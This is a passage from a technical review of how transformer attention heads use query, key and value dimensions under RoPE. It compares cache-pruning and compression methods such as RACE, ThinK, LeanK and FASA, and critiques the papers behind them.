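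### Pruning level and task

RACE's success and ThinK's failure on Llama are compatible, because RACE removed at most half of the query and key dimensions. ThinK's average score was still 80.5 with 60% of Llama's key dimensions removed, and collapsed only at 70%. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because RACE shortens queries and keys for every token, including while the model reads the prompt, and also compresses values. ThinK prunes keys only after the model has read the prompt.

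The task made at least as much difference as the pruning level. With 70% of key dimensions removed, ThinK lowered Llama's LongBench score only from 52.4 to 49.4, and the score for finding the right passage stayed at 99.5. On GSM-Infinite's mathematical problems, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.19. Even within RULER, at the same length of 4,000 tokens, some tasks barely changed while others collapsed:

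| RULER task | Llama, unpruned | ThinK, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, first set | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Picking out the most common words | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Easiest needle test | 100.0 | 31.0 |
| Tracking variables | 99.4 | 23.6 |

When dimensions were selected by norm, the model could still answer questions, but it could not copy a specific string or follow a chain of assignments. A model can often answer a question when its heads attend only approximately to the relevant passage. Copying a string requires a head to attend to exactly the right tokens, so a small error in the attention scores can make the answer wrong.

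Perplexity and short multiple-choice tasks, which Tenison and colleagues used to compare criteria, would mostly miss a loss of retrieval. When RACE halved the cache of Llama 3.2 3B, the LongBench average fell from 43.0 to 26.5 and the passage-retrieval score from 75 to 5.75, but average accuracy on 15 short tasks fell only from 0.60 to 0.52. The loss of retrieval wasn't specific to norms. With the same cache size, RAP scored 5 on passage retrieval, and PALU, which stores keys and values in compressed form and rebuilds the keys, scored 9.

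Pair energy has therefore not been compared with a learned mask on exact retrieval, with the same number of dimensions in each head and no retraining. Other norms did worst on this test.

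## Which query and key dimensions do trained models rely on?

Heads that match content, including those that retrieve facts from far back in a text, rely mainly on the dimensions in slow rotary pairs. Heads that attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token, rely mainly on those in fast pairs. Averaging over a whole model can therefore hide how much some heads rely on fast pairs.

### The norm profile of Gemma 7B

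Barbero and colleagues measured query and key norms in Gemma 7B, which has 16 heads per layer and 128 rotary pairs per head. In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs had much larger average norms than the rest. Fast pairs had noticeable norms mainly in the first and last layers. Within single heads, the largest norms formed narrow bands, often one slow pair wide.

The query profile looked almost the same for Italian and Chinese prompts, Python code and sums of large numbers. Llama 3.1 8B also had its largest norms in slow pairs, despite its larger RoPE base. The next table uses Barbero and colleagues' estimates of where the bands begin in each model. They put the rotation speed where Llama's bands begin at about 0.0001 radians per token, but their formula gives 0.00027.

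| | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE base | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Speed where the bands begin (radians per token) | 0.00063 | 0.00027 |
| Rotation at that speed over 8,192 tokens | 0.8 of a turn | 0.4 of a turn |
| Share of pairs at least that slow | about 20% | about 38% |

The bands begin at similar speeds in the two models but at different places in the order of pairs. This suggests that a pair only has to be slow enough for the model to use it in this way, and that a larger base gives the model more such pairs. However, two models are too few to establish a threshold, and norms can overstate a slow pair's influence. Barbero and colleagues also point out that the middle pairs have small but nonzero norms, so they could still play a role.

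### How a fast pair finds the previous token

In Gemma's first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their large norms in fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token itself, and head 8 attends to the token just before it. Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE makes such heads possible. Their construction for the previous token works as follows:

1. All tokens have the same query arrow and the same key arrow, so content makes no difference to the score.
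2. Before rotation, the key arrow is one token's worth of rotation ahead of the query arrow. In the fastest pair, this is 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.
3. RoPE turns the query at position $i$ by $i$ steps and the key at position $i-1$ by $i-1$ steps. The key's head start makes up for the missing step, so the two arrows line up exactly.
4. At any other distance the arrows point in different directions, and the score is lower.

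If $A$ is the product of the two lengths, the pair adds $A\cos\big((i-j-1)\,\theta_p\big)$ to the dot product. The next table shows what three of Gemma's pairs would add to the score if each added 10 at its peak.

| Tokens back | Pair 1 (fastest) | Pair 11 | Pairs 1 and 11 together | Pair 128 (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
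| 4 | −9.9 | 1.1 | −8.8 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 9.6 | −9.8 | −0.2 | 10.0 |
| 14 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 19.1 | 10.0 |

Pair 1 almost peaks again seven tokens back, because it has nearly completed a full turn. Pair 11 turns about half as fast and cancels that second peak. The two line up again 14 tokens back, so a head needs more pairs to single out the previous token in a longer text. The slowest pair adds the same amount to every score, so it can't help single out that token.

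A head without RoPE or any other position information can't produce this pattern alone. Barbero and colleagues prove this using a start marker followed by the same token twice. The two copies have identical keys, so they receive equal attention and neither can get more than half. The proof doesn't rule out several layers producing the pattern together, but Gemma has such heads in its first layer, where no earlier layer could have contributed.

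Barbero and colleagues checked whether Gemma uses this construction by comparing attention scores with their upper limit, which a head reaches only if query and key line up perfectly. In head 5, the current token's score was mostly 70 to 81% of the limit. In head 8, the previous token's score was 18 to 45% of it. They expected head 8 to fall further short because it has to learn a different starting angle for each pair of dimensions.

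They call the learned construction "strikingly similar" to their own, but that description fits head 5 better than head 8. Head 8 still works. On the tokens they list, the previous token scored at least 10.6 points higher than the current one, enough to give it about 40,000 times as much attention.

### Why recall tests miss these heads

Removing the fast-rotating dimensions from a previous-token head would destroy its attention pattern, but a test of long-distance recall might not reveal this. Bayram, and Chiang and Yogatama, zeroed fast-rotating dimensions only in retrieval heads, so previous-token heads kept all of theirs.

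LeanK's mask covers every head but does not apply to the most recent tokens, which include the one that a previous-token head needs. The mask can therefore delete all the head's other keys without hurting performance, but the head may still need some key dimensions.

Previous-token heads may also contribute to recall indirectly, through the induction circuit that Cheng and colleagues describe. The first head in this circuit copies information from each token to the one after it. The second attends to earlier tokens whose predecessor resembles the current token, which lets the model repeat what came next last time. If a model uses this circuit to copy a passphrase, removing fast dimensions from the first head would damage recall, even though removing them from retrieval heads does not.

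### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

The previous-token head is one of the fixed-distance heads that Cheng and colleagues studied. The queries or keys in these heads are nearly the same for every token. To test whether this attention pattern depends on meaning, they ran Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens. Most of these heads gave the token at their usual distance at least half as much attention as they did on real text, and many gave it as much or more.

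Cheng and colleagues also examined why the vectors in the first layer are nearly identical. In Gemma and Llama, the token vectors all have a similar component along one direction, and the head's weights pick out that direction. The researchers attribute the similarity in Qwen to large bias terms, which add the same vector to every query or key. However, one sentence in the paper describes the biases as smaller than the rest of the query or key, which contradicts this explanation and may be a mistake.

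Cheng and colleagues divided the pairs by frequency into fast, medium and slow groups. For each group, they left six pairs unrotated, recalculated the attention weights and measured how much attention remained at the head's usual distance. Attention at that distance fell most for the fast group, mildly for the medium group and least for the slow group.

This experiment removed the rotation of the slow pairs but kept their dimensions. A slow pair hardly rotates over a few tokens, so removing its rotation would have little effect at short range anyway. But deleting the slow pairs should also do little harm in these heads, because a constant key in a slow pair adds nearly the same amount to every attention score, and the softmax cancels any amount added equally to all scores.

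With a lower threshold, Cheng and colleagues also found heads that favour distances of more than 1,000 tokens. These heads give the favoured token an average attention weight of only about 0.001, so they are much less specialised than a head that attends almost entirely to the previous token.

### A head that uses both fast and slow pairs

Barbero and colleagues found one head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. They conclude that the head uses its fastest-rotating dimension pairs to pick out the previous position, and pair 119, one of the slowest, to attend to the marker when the previous token is not an apostrophe.

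In pair 119, ordinary tokens have a query arrow of about (−4.1, 11.3) and a key arrow of about (11.2, −3.5). The marker's key arrow is about (−2.5, 1.3). The pair therefore contributes −85.5 to the dot product for an ordinary token and +24.9 for the marker. Dividing by 16, the square root of the head's 256 dimensions, gives −5.3 and +1.6.

With all pairs included, an apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the marker scores about 2, and other tokens score between 0 and −12. The marker therefore scores highest when the previous token isn't an apostrophe. Without pair 119, the marker would drop to about 0.4 and the highest-scoring other tokens would rise to about 5, so the head would no longer favor the marker when there is no apostrophe.

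This pair has a very large norm but carries little information. Ordinary tokens all have roughly the same key in it, so it only separates the marker from everything else. Barbero and colleagues call such bands semantic channels, meaning that they carry information about what a token is, but here that information is only whether the token is the marker.

The fallback also has a limited range. Pair 119 turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. With the arrows given above, its contribution for the marker would still be about +21 at a distance of 8,000 tokens, roughly Gemma's maximum context, but would become negative beyond about 11,000. Barbero and colleagues prove more generally that, for a head with a single rotary pair, rotation will make some other token outscore the one the head should attend to if the text is long enough.

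### Separating position from content

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions of positional and symbolic behaviour. A head acts positionally on a text if each score depends only on the token's position, and symbolically if each score depends only on which token is there. Shuffling the earlier tokens distinguishes the two, because positional scores stay in place while symbolic scores move with the tokens.

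A head can do both only if it attends to all the earlier tokens equally. Let $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ be the change in the score at a given place after a shuffle, and $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ the change in the score of a given token after it moves. With bars for averages over all shuffles and places, Urrutia and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Var}(s) \;\le\; \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^2} + \overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^2}$$

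If both averages are small, the scores hardly differ from one another, so the softmax gives the tokens nearly equal weights.

Urrutia and colleagues then measured every head in Gemma 2 2B. Their prompt contained 256 statements about people's favourite colours and ended with a question about one person. They swapped blocks of the text and used cosine similarity to compare the attention weights before and after.

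For example, suppose two blocks receive weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and the weights at those positions stay the same after the blocks are swapped. The head gets a positional score of 1, but it also gets a symbolic score of 0.6, the cosine similarity between (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). A moderately high score is therefore weak evidence of either behaviour.

Heads tended to be positional in early layers and symbolic in late layers. Scoring each rotary pair separately gave a sharper division, with slow pairs behaving symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally. In some heads the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which means their attention was almost uniform. Urrutia and colleagues ran similar analyses on four other models.

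The result for the fastest pairs seems to conflict with Gemma's previous-token head, but the way attention was measured may explain the conflict. Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over each block. The fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens, roughly the length of one statement, so averaging over a statement would smooth out most of its variation. They also measured attention only from the end of the prompt. Their result suggests that the fastest pairs can't help choose among 256 statements, but it is little evidence about whether they help find a neighbouring token.

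### Controlling the frequencies

Urrutia and colleagues ran a causal test on models with one layer and one head. They gave the head a single rotary pair, set its rotation speed, and trained the model on one of two tasks. In the first, the model had to return the symbol at a given position. In the second, it had to find a given symbol and return the number attached to it. Models with slow pairs failed the first task, and models with fast pairs failed the second.

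For the position task, their proof also limits how fast the pair can turn. If it turns by more than $2\pi/n$ radians per token, it completes more than one turn over a text of $n$ tokens, and several positions can get the highest score. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.006 radians per token, in the middle of the range for Gemma or Llama. The best speed for a positional head therefore depends on its task. Finding the previous token requires fast pairs, but picking out any one of 1,000 positions with a single pair requires a slower one.

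A third task required both skills, because the model had to return the number attached to the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. A head with one pair couldn't solve this, but a head with one unrotated pair and one slowly rotating pair could. The unrotated pair can match the symbol while the rotating pair gives more weight to the more recent copy.

In these small models, the choice of speed determined which tasks the head could learn, but in the language models Urrutia and colleagues only observed an association between speed and behaviour.

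Chiang and Yogatama's mask scores fit the results for slow pairs of dimensions, which tend to score higher in heads that attend more to the documents. Fast pairs tend to score lower in those heads, except in Qwen. This may be because some of Qwen's retrieval heads use position as well as content, as Gemma's apostrophe head does, but the mask scores can't confirm this.

### Stability across tasks and lengths

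Zhang and colleagues found correlations close to 1 when they compared the importance of key dimensions across tasks and text lengths. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested stability in another way in *FASA*. The FASA method speeds up attention in long texts by using a few rotary pairs in each head to guess which earlier tokens matter, then computing ordinary attention to those tokens with all the dimensions.

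To choose the pairs, Wang and colleagues rank the earlier tokens twice, once by the head's full score $s$ and once by the contribution $s^{(p)}$ of a single pair. The pair's agreement is the overlap between the top $K$ tokens in each ranking:

$$\text{CA}_p = \frac{\big|\text{Top}_K(s) \cap \text{Top}_K(s^{(p)})\big|}{K}$$

This measure avoids two weaknesses of norms. Adding the same amount to all of a pair's contributions or moving scale from queries to keys doesn't change the pair's ranking of tokens. However, the measure ignores the size of the contributions, so a pair with tiny contributions scores well if it ranks the tokens correctly.

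About 90% or more of the pairs had low agreement with their head, typically below 0.15. Each head has 64 pairs, and the next table shows the percentage of the head's most-attended tokens that its best pairs found together.

| Tokens chosen by | Top 64 | Top 1,024 | Top 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.0 | 25.5 | 51.1 |
| 8 best pairs | 43.0 | 62.6 | 76.1 |
| 16 best pairs | 55.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 |

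The 8 best pairs identify the top 64 tokens far better than chance, but even the 16 best miss almost half of them, so the other pairs evidently also affect which tokens a head attends to most. FASA still works well on LongBench, where Qwen2.5 7B averaged 47.9 with it and 47.8 with ordinary attention. This doesn't show that the other 48 pairs are unnecessary, because FASA uses all 64 pairs when it computes attention to the 256 tokens it selects.

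FASA chooses each head's pairs once, in advance, and only the choice of tokens changes with the query. When Wang and colleagues repeated the choice of pairs on different datasets, the selections overlapped by more than 70% in every model, compared with about 25% for two random sets of 16 pairs. Most of the selection is therefore stable, although up to 30% of it could depend on the text. Accuracy also barely changed with the calibration data, but that is weaker evidence of stability because the final step uses all the pairs.

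Qwen needs a second LeanK mask on long texts, possibly because it uses a modified version of RoPE on them rather than because of their length itself.

### Does RoPE cause the pattern?

RoPE probably explains why models favour slow pairs, but not why heads concentrate on a few dimensions. Chiang and Yogatama's artificial head favoured slow dimensions only when they trained it with RoPE. But Wang and colleagues also found concentrated agreement in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which applies RoPE to only part of each query and key, and in Baichuan-13B, which instead of RoPE uses ALiBi, a bias added to each score according to distance.

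In Baichuan, only heads 19 to 31 showed this concentration. In the other heads, most dimensions had an agreement of about 0.7. This agreement may come more from the distance bias than from the dimensions themselves, because a bias towards nearby tokens would make every dimension's ranking look alike. Even so, the concentration in heads 19 to 31 suggests that a head can concentrate on a few dimensions without any rotation.

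Barbero and colleagues tested which rotations a model needs by training versions of Gemma 2B from scratch. They kept all the dimensions but left some pairs unrotated, and trained each version for 10,000 steps on texts of 8,192 tokens. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instructions.

| Pairs left unrotated | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
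| None (standard RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The model did at least as well without rotation in the slowest quarter of dimensions. This suggests that slow dimensions are useful because they hardly rotate and can match content at any distance. The result counts against Bayram's explanation that they encode long-range position, at least for texts of this length. The improvement is too small to mean much on its own, especially since Barbero and colleagues report only one result per version.

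Rotating only the fastest quarter of dimension pairs kept about 83% of RoPE's advantage over no rotation on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. These pairs tend to have the smallest norms, yet they can supply most of the benefit of position information. But rotating all the pairs except these reduced performance only slightly on FlanV2 and not at all on Wikipedia, so a model trained without fast rotation can learn to use the medium-speed pairs instead.

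## Are value dimensions used differently from query and key dimensions?

Value dimensions don't show the preference for slow frequencies that appears in queries and keys, because RoPE doesn't rotate values. It's less clear whether a head needs more value dimensions than key dimensions. Values also need different measurements, since they affect what a head outputs but not where it attends.

### What a value dimension contributes

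If $r_i$ is the head's averaged value vector and $o_c$ is column $c$ of the output matrix, the head adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$W_O\, r_i = \sum_{c=1}^{d} r_i[c]\, o_c$$

Dimension $c$ therefore contributes a vector of length $|r_i[c]|\,\|o_c\|$. The norm of the value entries alone leaves out both the attention weights and the output column. In this example, a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1:

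| Value entries | Norm of entries | Weighted average | Length of output column | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −9 | 9.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 and 6 | 8.5 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The dimension with the smallest norm contributes the most. In related work on choosing which tokens to keep in the cache, Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty argue in *Value-Guided KV Compression for LLMs via Approximated CUR Decomposition* that attention scores alone overlook what the value vectors add to the output. Their method selects tokens, not dimensions.

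Multiplying the average by the column length corrects for scale, because doubling a value row and halving its output column leaves the product unchanged. This correction doesn't make single dimensions meaningful, since any invertible matrix can still mix them. Contributions can also cancel. If two output columns have the same length but point in opposite directions, and the averages they multiply are equal, deleting both dimensions changes nothing, however large each contribution is.

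### Value norms and very large activations

Barbero and colleagues plotted value norms in Gemma 7B as they had query and key norms, and found no concentration in the entries that match the slowest-rotating query and key pairs. They suggest that training shrinks the faster pairs because rotation makes them less useful, and that this reason doesn't apply to the matching value entries. The plot works as a control and supports the view that RoPE causes the pattern in queries and keys, but it doesn't show that heads use their value dimensions evenly.

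In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) looked for dimensions with exceptionally large activations. For each dimension of a head, they computed the L2 norm over the tokens in a text. They counted the dimension as "massive" if its norm was more than five times the average for that head.

In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with RoPE, the large query and key dimensions were concentrated among those that RoPE rotates slowly, at similar indices in different heads. Values showed no such pattern, and neither did queries and keys in GPT-2 and other models without RoPE. The difference between queries and values is partly expected, because value dimensions have no shared meaning across heads, so large ones would have no reason to line up.

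Jin and colleagues then replaced the very large query and key entries with an average while the model read the prompt. As a control, they replaced the smallest entries. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Original | Largest entries replaced | Smallest entries replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9 | 4.0 | 77.4 |
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 95.4 | 11.0 | 95.4 |
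| Repeating a short passkey | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Facts about cities | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |
| Facts about celebrities | 95.0 | 73.0 | 95.5 |

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results. Replacing the largest entries with zero instead of the average also sharply reduced Llama's mathematics score, to 1.6. Jin and colleagues conclude that the very large activations matter much more for using information in the prompt than for recalling facts learned in training.

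The damage seems broader than that. A model that ignored the reviews and labelled each one positive or negative should still get about half of them right, so a score of 11% suggests that this model often gave no usable answer. Its perplexity on these texts also rose to about 80, and its output became very repetitive.

One possible cause is that the replacement disrupted heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which uses a slow pair with a very large norm to attend to the start marker when no other token matches. Without that pair, such heads would add unwanted content from ordinary tokens.

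The control is also weak, because the smallest entries add little to any score. Replacing medium-sized entries would have been a better test of whether the largest ones are special. Jin and colleagues didn't disrupt any values, so their results can't show that value dimensions matter less.

### Keeping directions instead of dimensions

Because values don't rotate, a compression method can combine value dimensions freely. RACE selects whole rotary pairs for queries and keys, but Tenison and colleagues treat values differently:

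1. They stack each head's value vectors from the calibration text into a matrix.
2. They apply singular value decomposition and keep the directions with the largest singular values, as the columns of a matrix $P$.
3. They fold $P$ into the weights, so that $W_V' = P^\top W_V$ and $W_O' = W_O P$.

The head then adds $W_O P P^\top r_i$ to the residual stream instead of $W_O r_i$. The cache stores only the shorter value vectors, and the model never has to rebuild the full ones. Each direction can be a combination of all 128 value dimensions, so keeping 64 directions out of 128 doesn't mean that the head uses 64 particular dimensions.

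For a given number of directions, this choice reproduces the calibration values with the smallest total squared error. It may not minimize the error in the head's output, because it ignores the output matrix. Suppose a head's averaged values typically have size 10 along one direction and size 2 along another, and the output matrix multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1. If the stored values have similar proportions, a method that keeps one direction will keep the first, which contributes 1 to the output, and discard the second, which contributes 2.

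Applying the decomposition to the head outputs $W_O r_i$ would avoid this. It would account for both the attention weights and the output matrix, and wouldn't depend on the arbitrary choice of value dimensions. With grouped-query attention, it would have to combine the outputs of all the heads that share the same values. Tenison and colleagues' comparison of seven selection criteria covers only queries and keys, so it's unclear how much worse their simpler rule for values is.

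### The case for thin keys and full values

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thin Keys, Full Values* that heads need far fewer dimensions to select tokens than to carry their content. They reason that queries and keys only have to rank tokens, while values must preserve the information that the model passes on.

They support the first half with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that $N$ points fit into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$ with the distances between them approximately preserved. They assume that language models need to distinguish a few hundred kinds of tokens, and estimate that 10 to 20 dimensions per head are enough.

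The lemma doesn't lead to that estimate, because the multiplier in front of the logarithm can be large. One standard version needs about 270 dimensions to keep the squared distances among 256 points within 50% of their original size. But ranking can take far fewer dimensions than the lemma suggests. For example, suppose 16 keys are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions. A query that points in the same direction as one key scores highest with that key, and the next-best keys score 92% as much. Longer vectors widen the gap between these scores. The lemma also applies to any set of points, including value vectors, so it gives no reason to treat values differently from queries and keys.

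The experiments give stronger evidence about keys. A small model that had to copy the token eight places back needed only one query-key dimension per head. Another small model, which had to look up one of 16 labels, reached 65.2% accuracy with one dimension per head and 100% with two.

Yao and colleagues also trained language models from scratch with a quarter of the usual query and key dimensions. Perplexity rose by 4.3% in a 125-million-parameter model with RoPE. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 query-key dimensions per head instead of 128, perplexity was 9.2, compared with 9.3 for the full version. That model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced version might perform modestly worse than the full one with longer training. These results show that heads can learn to work with few query and key dimensions, but they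 don't show that existing models use so few.

For existing models, they use singular value decomposition to split the key matrix into two thinner matrices. The cache stores the output of the first, and the query weights absorb the second. Xu and colleagues had already found that a few singular values held most of the energy in a Llama model's attention, which suggested this could work.

Halving the rank of GPT-2's keys raised perplexity from 24.9 to 25.4, and cutting it to a quarter raised perplexity to 31.3. Cutting the query rank to a quarter instead raised perplexity to 70.0. The dot product uses key and query dimensions in matched pairs, so these results don't mean that a head needs fewer key dimensions than query dimensions. As written, the method decomposes the key matrix of a whole layer, so at a quarter of the rank each GPT-2 head could still have 64-dimensional keys, drawn from 192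 directions that all 12 heads share.

Retraining the query and key weights closed most of the gap. With a quarter of the key rank, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 19.1 for an uncompressed model with the same retraining. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 6.03 and 5.91. The loss was larger in mathematics, with a GSM8K score of 25.8 against 29.9. Retraining on GSM8K's training questions narrowed that gap to about 2 points.

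### Do values need their full width?

Yao and colleagues never reduced the number of value dimensions in a head, so they didn't test the second half of their claim. Their comparison with grouped-query attention is the closest they came. The table shows how many numbers each 125-million-parameter model stores per token in each layer:

| Design | Keys | Values | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 768 | 768 | 23.07 |
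| Half-width keys | 384 | 768 | 23.22 |
| Quarter-width keys | 192 | 768 | 24.09 |
| 6 key-value heads | 384 | 384 | 23.15 |
| 4 key-value heads | 256 | 256 | 23.32 |

The model with 6 key-value heads stores as many key numbers as the model with half-width keys but half as many value numbers, and its perplexity is slightly lower. A layer can therefore store much less value information with little loss in performance, at least in small models trained that way from the start. Each head still reads 64 value dimensions, so the comparison doesn't show how many a single head needs.

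A head uses keys to select tokens and values to carry content, but keys can also contain information about that content. *LowRAM* (2026) describes a method that predicts stored values from keys. When the key matrix is square and invertible, a token's key determines its vector, and therefore its value, exactly. With grouped-query attention the matrix is not square, and the method predicts much of the value cache but works better for some tokens than for others.

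### Reducing keys and values together

Tenison and colleagues' results allow a more direct test in existing models. They compared two ways of shrinking the cache by a quarter. One removes a quarter of the key dimensions and a quarter of the value dimensions, and the other removes half of the key dimensions and leaves the values intact. The table gives perplexity, with average accuracy on 15 short tasks in brackets:

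| Method and model | A quarter of each removed | Half of keys removed |
|---|---|---|
| RACE, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.97 (0.660) | 10.92 (0.661) |
| RACE, Llama 3.2 3B | 14.52 (0.584) | 14.78 (0.571) |
| RACE, Granite 4.1 3B | 13.15 (0.607) | 13.04 (0.577) |
| PALU, Qwen2.5 7B | 12.29 (0.650) | 11.33 (0.668) |
| PALU, Llama 3.2 3B | 14.72 (0.585) | 14.40 (0.583) |
| PALU, Granite 4.1 3B | 13.62 (0.601) | 11.92 (0.628) |
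| EigenAttention, Qwen2.5 7B | 11.04 (0.647) | 10.04 (0.658) |
| EigenAttention, Llama 3.2 3B | 16.35 (0.576) | 14.55 (0.589) |
| EigenAttention, Granite 4.1 3B | 13.48 (0.601) | 29.25 (0.408) |

Keeping full values brought no clear benefit with RACE, and accuracy was lower in two of the three models. Keeping full values with PALU lowered perplexity in all three. EigenAttention also did better with full values, except on Granite, where its performance collapsed.

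RoPE may explain the difference. PALU and EigenAttention can store keys along any directions, while RACE has to discard whole rotary pairs, and a single key direction can spread over many pairs. A RoPE model may therefore select tokens using few key directions but still need many of the dimensions in which it stores its keys. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Tenison and colleagues retrained the RACE models and describe no such retraining for PALU or EigenAttention.

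Cutting the values further was expensive. The next table shows RACE's perplexity as it halves first the queries and keys, then the values too:

| Model | Original | Queries and keys halved | Values halved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.98 | 10.92 | 13.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.40 | 14.78 | 16.02 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 11.58 | 13.04 | 16.21 |

In Qwen and Granite, halving the values did more damage than halving the queries and keys, which fits Yao and colleagues' claim. In Llama, the two steps did about the same damage. But the values were halved second, in models that had already lost half their query and key dimensions, and retraining may have hidden some of the damage from the first step. Tenison and colleagues don't report a version with full keys and halved values, which would separate these effects. RAP also did better with equal budgets for keys and values than with budgets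 based on Fisher scores, which is a reason not to favour values too much.

Tenison and colleagues also tested the Thin Keys method on Llama. Removing half the query and key dimensions gave a perplexity of 84.8, compared with 14.8 for RACE. They retrained RACE but mention no retraining for Thin Keys, so the comparison is unfair. However, Yao and colleagues report that halving the key rank in Mistral 7B raised perplexity by only 1.7% before any retraining.

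RoPE is a more likely reason for this discrepancy than differences between models, though those could account for some of it. Yao and colleagues' derivation leaves out the rotation that RoPE applies between query and key. With that rotation in between, the query weights can't absorb half of the key matrix unless the method keeps rotary pairs separate. If their Mistral figures come from low-rank keys at full length, they don't show how well the shortened keys would work.

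### Learned masks for values

LeanK saves 16 to 18% of value memory, but it does not mask value dimensions. Zhang and colleagues explain that the saving comes from heads that lost all their key dimensions and so no longer need the middle tokens' values. Every head keeps all its value dimensions for the tokens it can still attend to. The percentages therefore reflect how many heads can do without distant tokens, not which value dimensions a head uses.

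Few studies have learned masks over value dimensions. Chiang and Yogatama masked only queries. Gao and colleagues masked individual value dimensions, but in small transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Ahmad and colleagues learned masks over directions in GPT-2 Small's value-output matrices, and STAR-KV learns how many value directions to keep in larger models. None of these studies learned a mask over individual value dimensions in an ordinary large language model.

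LeanK's training objective could work for such a mask with little change. Multipliers on the value entries would affect the last layer's vectors, as multipliers on the keys do, so the error would include the effect of the output matrix and later layers. The resulting mask would show which value dimensions a developer could delete from that particular model. To learn how many dimensions the head needs in any equivalent version, researchers would have to mask directions instead of individual dimensions.
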